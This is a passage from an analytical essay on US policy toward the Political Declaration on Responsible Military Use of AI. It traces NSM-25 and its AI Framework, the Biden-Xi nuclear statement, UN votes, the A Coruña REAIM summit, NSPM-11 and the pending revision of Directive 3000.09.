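Then the lawyers would have to decide whether the software was high-impact. Recommending targets is not on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but the software would very likely meet the general definition, since a commander could strike mainly because of what it recommended. The army might argue that the commander weighs several sources and that the software is not a "principal basis" for the decision. Automation bias would weaken this argument, because a commander who approves nearly every recommendation is not weighing much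 else.

As a user of high-impact AI, the army would have to show that the software did the job better than other methods, test it realistically, train its operators and list it in the annual inventory. In an urgent campaign, the Pentagon's chief AI officer could waive the independent evaluation for a year after finding in writing that the evaluation would unacceptably impede critical operations. If engineers later built the software into a weapon system, Directive 3000.09 would apply instead.

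On the White House press call, the reporter Katrina Manson said that American forces were already using Maven, a Pentagon AI system, to support strikes in the Middle East, and asked about the safety of AI targeting. One official pointed to the AI Framework and the declaration, and another added Directive 3000.09, but neither explained which of these applied to Maven.

### Praise and criticism

The administration's main argument for the rules was that they would speed up AI adoption. "Uncertainty breeds caution," Sullivan said, comparing the memorandum to the safety standards that had let early railroads run faster trains. An official on the press call said agencies experiment less when they do not know what law and policy allow. CSIS found this convincing and added that officials in large bureaucracies avoid new tools for fear of breaking rules they have never heard of. The argument is plausible,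 though nobody supported it with an example from a military AI program.

Outside experts widely praised the memorandum's emphasis on responsibility and its provisions on unclassified reports and privacy oversight, according to *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). CSIS called the memorandum a landmark but doubted that the agencies would carry it out easily, because they had struggled for years with the same hiring and procurement reforms.

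The American Civil Liberties Union was much more critical. In a statement that Liang quotes, it warned that the policy had "few substantive safeguards" and largely let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks. Patrick Toomey of its National Security Project said the policy lacked transparency, independent oversight and ways for individuals to hold the government to account.

The text of the White House framework supports much of this criticism. The chief AI officer who grants waivers must also promote the use of AI and remove barriers to it. The public would learn how many waivers an agency had granted, but not necessarily for which systems or why. Still, the rules went well beyond the declaration, because they required agencies to report skipped tests to the national security adviser.

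### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2024, the AI Framework restored the American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that the drafters had cut from the declaration a year earlier. One of its nine prohibitions forbade agencies to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Like the February 2023 clause, the prohibition covered the steps that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. However, it bound only American agencies, and the Deputies Committee could amend it like any other part of the Framework.

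Getting other nuclear powers to agree was harder. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 June, Chhabra said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States wanted every country to accept its rule against autonomous systems in nuclear launch decisions, and that China did not agree. The Washington Times reported that China had rejected such limits at the Geneva talks. This is an American account of a private meeting, so it is unclear whether China objected to the principle or to signing up to an American version of it.

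Five months later, China accepted a version of the commitment when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Liang writes that the two leaders "renewed" this commitment, but Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made the statement before and had not agreed on it when Biden and Xi met a year earlier.

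In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan would not explain why China had changed its position. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI.

The Lima statement is narrower than both the AI Framework's rule and the old clause because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision. A government could let AI alone judge whether missiles were on their way, leave the order to fire with a human leader, and still comply with the statement. The statement also does not define human control or provide a way to verify it. The two leaders also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, but did not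 adopt any measures like those in the declaration.

A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. He had none and said the incoming administration would make its own decisions.

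## What happened to the declaration after January 2025

The United States appears to remain an endorsing state, but it no longer leads the declaration. The process stopped when the administration changed in January 2025, according to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Five months later, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* said that Washington "has suspended its efforts", despite considerable support among like-minded states. Neither article describes a formal decision. There is no sign that the Trump administration has withdrawn from the declaration, and no confirmed public statement reaffirming it.

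The American paper for the UN secretary-general's 2025 report still gave the number of states endorsing the declaration as of March, two months into Trump's term. But American statements on military AI at the General Assembly that autumn did not mention the declaration. Two works from 2026, by Grantland and colleagues and by Bruun and colleagues, cite the text at a State Department web address, so it was probably still online, although citations often remain in use after a page is taken down. It is unclear which office at the State Department or the NSC, if any, is now responsible for the declaration.

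The declaration ends with commitments to continue discussions and to promote the measures to other countries. Stopping the meetings is hard to reconcile with those commitments. A government that no longer does either is not keeping them, even if its armed forces test their software well.

The silence fits the administration's wider policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Grantland and colleagues quote, said that "too many" international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations or cultural agendas at odds with American values. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. Just Security notes that the strategy would replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and that its only limit on military AI is "any lawful use". The declaration calls for more than lawful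 use. Most of its ten measures are about testing, training and design rather than law, and an army can lawfully use a badly tested system, at least until it fails.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against it, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. A year earlier the United States had supported the first resolution on the subject, according to Just Security. The new resolution, again put forward by the Netherlands and South Korea, provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva about the secretary-general's 2025 report.

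The vote divided the declaration's supporters. Israel sided with the United States, but Austria, Canada and Portugal were among the resolution's co-sponsors, according to Bruun and colleagues. All three had led working groups under the declaration.

The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 6 November. The United States' *Explanation of vote* warned that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with control over American "warfighters". It also called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty.

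The resolution creates no rules and no permanent body, so it hardly justifies this alarm on its own. The United States is really objecting to where such talks might lead. That worry has some basis, because the secretary-general had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI and many states want binding law, starting with autonomous weapons.

In the explanation, the diplomats welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN" but did not mention the declaration, the obvious example. They instead cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems and its ethical principles for AI as evidence that the United States was the "gold standard". Omitting the declaration does not amount to renouncing it, but officials who regarded it as current policy would have had good reason to mention it.

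The United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, after voting for Austria's previous one in 2024. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the new administration, and partly to geopolitical tensions and the resolution's wording.

The United States opposed a third resolution, introduced by Mexico, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) treats this opposition as part of the same pattern. But it is weaker evidence of a change, because Just Security reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

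### The A Coruña summit

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states that attended backed the outcome document, and neither the United States nor China did, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). More than 60 states, including the United States, had backed the Seoul document in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn add that both powers sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to South Korea.

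The United States does not seem to have given an official explanation. The content of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* can hardly be the whole reason. It calls for legal reviews, robust testing, defined uses, audit trails, and operator training on a system's limits, all of which the United States had been asking other governments to accept since 2023.

Some items go further than the declaration. The document encourages states to share information about their oversight arrangements where national security allows, to explore visits to one another's facilities and to consider ways of communicating in a crisis. It also states that AI which advises commanders should support human judgment, not replace it. The phrase "human judgment" is now missing from measure E. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete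 policies.

Several attendees told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that governments find it difficult to sign statements of principle that the great powers might oppose. If they are right, American withdrawal from this kind of diplomacy makes other countries less likely to sign. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

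China's absence is more puzzling. According to Just Security, it had rejected the Seoul document mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document does not mention nuclear weapons, but China still did not join.

### Geneva and the objection to separate forums

The United States did not attend the UN talks held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, so it made no statement there on the declaration. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. Participants reached no consensus on them, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, proposed that states work out possible next steps for the General Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

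Just Security reports that most states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process, and that for many the obvious choice was a working group open to every member state. One reason is the objection, which applies to the declaration as much as to REAIM, that initiatives outside the UN fragment discussion of the subject. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN secretary-general's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) records the view that such initiatives are useful but could undermine more inclusive ones.

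The practical side of the objection is probably stronger. Just Security points out that states of all sizes already struggle to participate fully in the UN's many working groups on subjects from biological weapons to outer space. A foreign ministry with two disarmament specialists cannot send them to Geneva, New York, a REAIM summit and an American plenary, and also write a national policy.

The usual reply is that these forums complement one another. REAIM's A Coruña document presents the summits as a way to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". REAIM brings in companies and researchers, while the declaration offered military officials closed meetings.

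This reply works better for meetings, since governments can learn different things at different ones, than for principles. When several sets of principles overlap, each government can pick the one it finds most comfortable, as Israel arguably did in 2024.

In Geneva, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and suggested moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members. The commission decides by consensus, so any single state can block it. The United States had done so earlier in 2026, when it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, leaving the commission to meet only informally about its working methods.

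The declaration depended on Washington to convene its meetings, a weakness that participants in the fragmentation debate tend to miss. Officials had planned to rotate the plenary among endorsing states, but no other state appears to have taken over since 2025. REAIM also lost American support, but it had other hosts, and Kenya announced in Geneva that it would hold the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

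### The memorandum that replaced NSM-25

Ten days before the Geneva talks began, Trump removed the declaration's strongest basis in American policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase does not name the AI Framework but almost certainly covers it, because the Framework existed to carry out NSM-25. The Framework had required American military AI to adhere to the declaration. The international endorsement survived, but a presidential instruction no longer supported it.

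The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention the declaration or international norms for military AI. NSM-25 had ordered the State Department to write a strategy for promoting such norms. NSPM-11 instead orders it to write a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI, drawing on findings from the intelligence agencies. Those agencies are to study foreign technology and its uses, as well as foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could address the declaration, but a secret document would be an odd place to carry out a commitment that states promised to make public.

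Parts of the declaration have counterparts in the new memorandum. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for the lawful use of AI at every level of command. Agencies must test their systems, and the director of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Fielded AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement is close to measure J. A new curriculum should teach staff about the limitations of AI, as measure G requires, but it does not specifically cover automation bias.

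Other measures have no clear equivalent. The public text does not require systems to be auditable, which is the subject of measure F. NSPM-11 forbids "ideological bias", but measure D is about unintended bias.

NSPM-11's most distinctive rules concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them within 30 days. These exceptions let an agency keep a contractor, whereas waivers under the AI Framework let an agency skip a safety practice.

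Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, connect these rules to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress may set such limits. The declaration does little to answer that question, because its measures are addressed to governments and do not cover what a supplier may refuse.

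### Continuity or change

Horowitz, now outside government, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11's policy for national security agencies. His main evidence is that both memoranda keep humans responsible for what AI does. He has doubts about implementation because, he writes, the White House has behaved as if executive power had no constraints, and human accountability works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances.

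Others see a much sharper break. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from governance first to adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Unlike the old one, it does not list prohibited and high-impact uses, and it refers to the privacy of American citizens although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The administration also presents the memorandum as a break, accusing NSM-25 in a White House fact sheet of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Not every advocacy group objected. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the plans for updated military policies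 and more technical staff.

EPIC is right that the nine prohibitions in the AI Framework lapsed with it, including the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Other laws or policies may still require human control. NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements. That policy is to stay close to the rules for other federal AI where appropriate, and it could restore some of the lost safeguards.

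Horowitz makes a reasonable case for continuity in how American agencies govern their own AI. But the Biden administration also pressed for shared international norms, as Nguyen points out, while the new approach brings testing in-house and writes assurance into contracts. This shift matters more for the declaration than any change in domestic governance.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, the weapons policy on which measure C is modeled, and ordered annual reviews after that. It specifies little about the content, except that the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Horowitz writes that people had already expected a revision and that the pace of technical change justifies one. He adds that a clearer text could help the public, which now closely scrutinizes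 a document meant for officials.

In questions published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops by mistake. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that adversaries might cause or exploit accidents to undermine American access to foreign bases and airspace. A Senate panel approved its own rules that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

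The definition of "autonomous weapons" was still disputed in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions.

No report of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publicizing it. The revision's content matters more to the declaration than its date, because the directive's two rounds of senior review are the main way the United States carries out measure C for autonomous weapons. Clearer definitions would leave those reviews intact. If the Pentagon narrowed or dropped the reviews to field weapons faster, the United States could be endorsing a measure it no longer followed, and the other endorsing states would have no plenary at which to ask about it.
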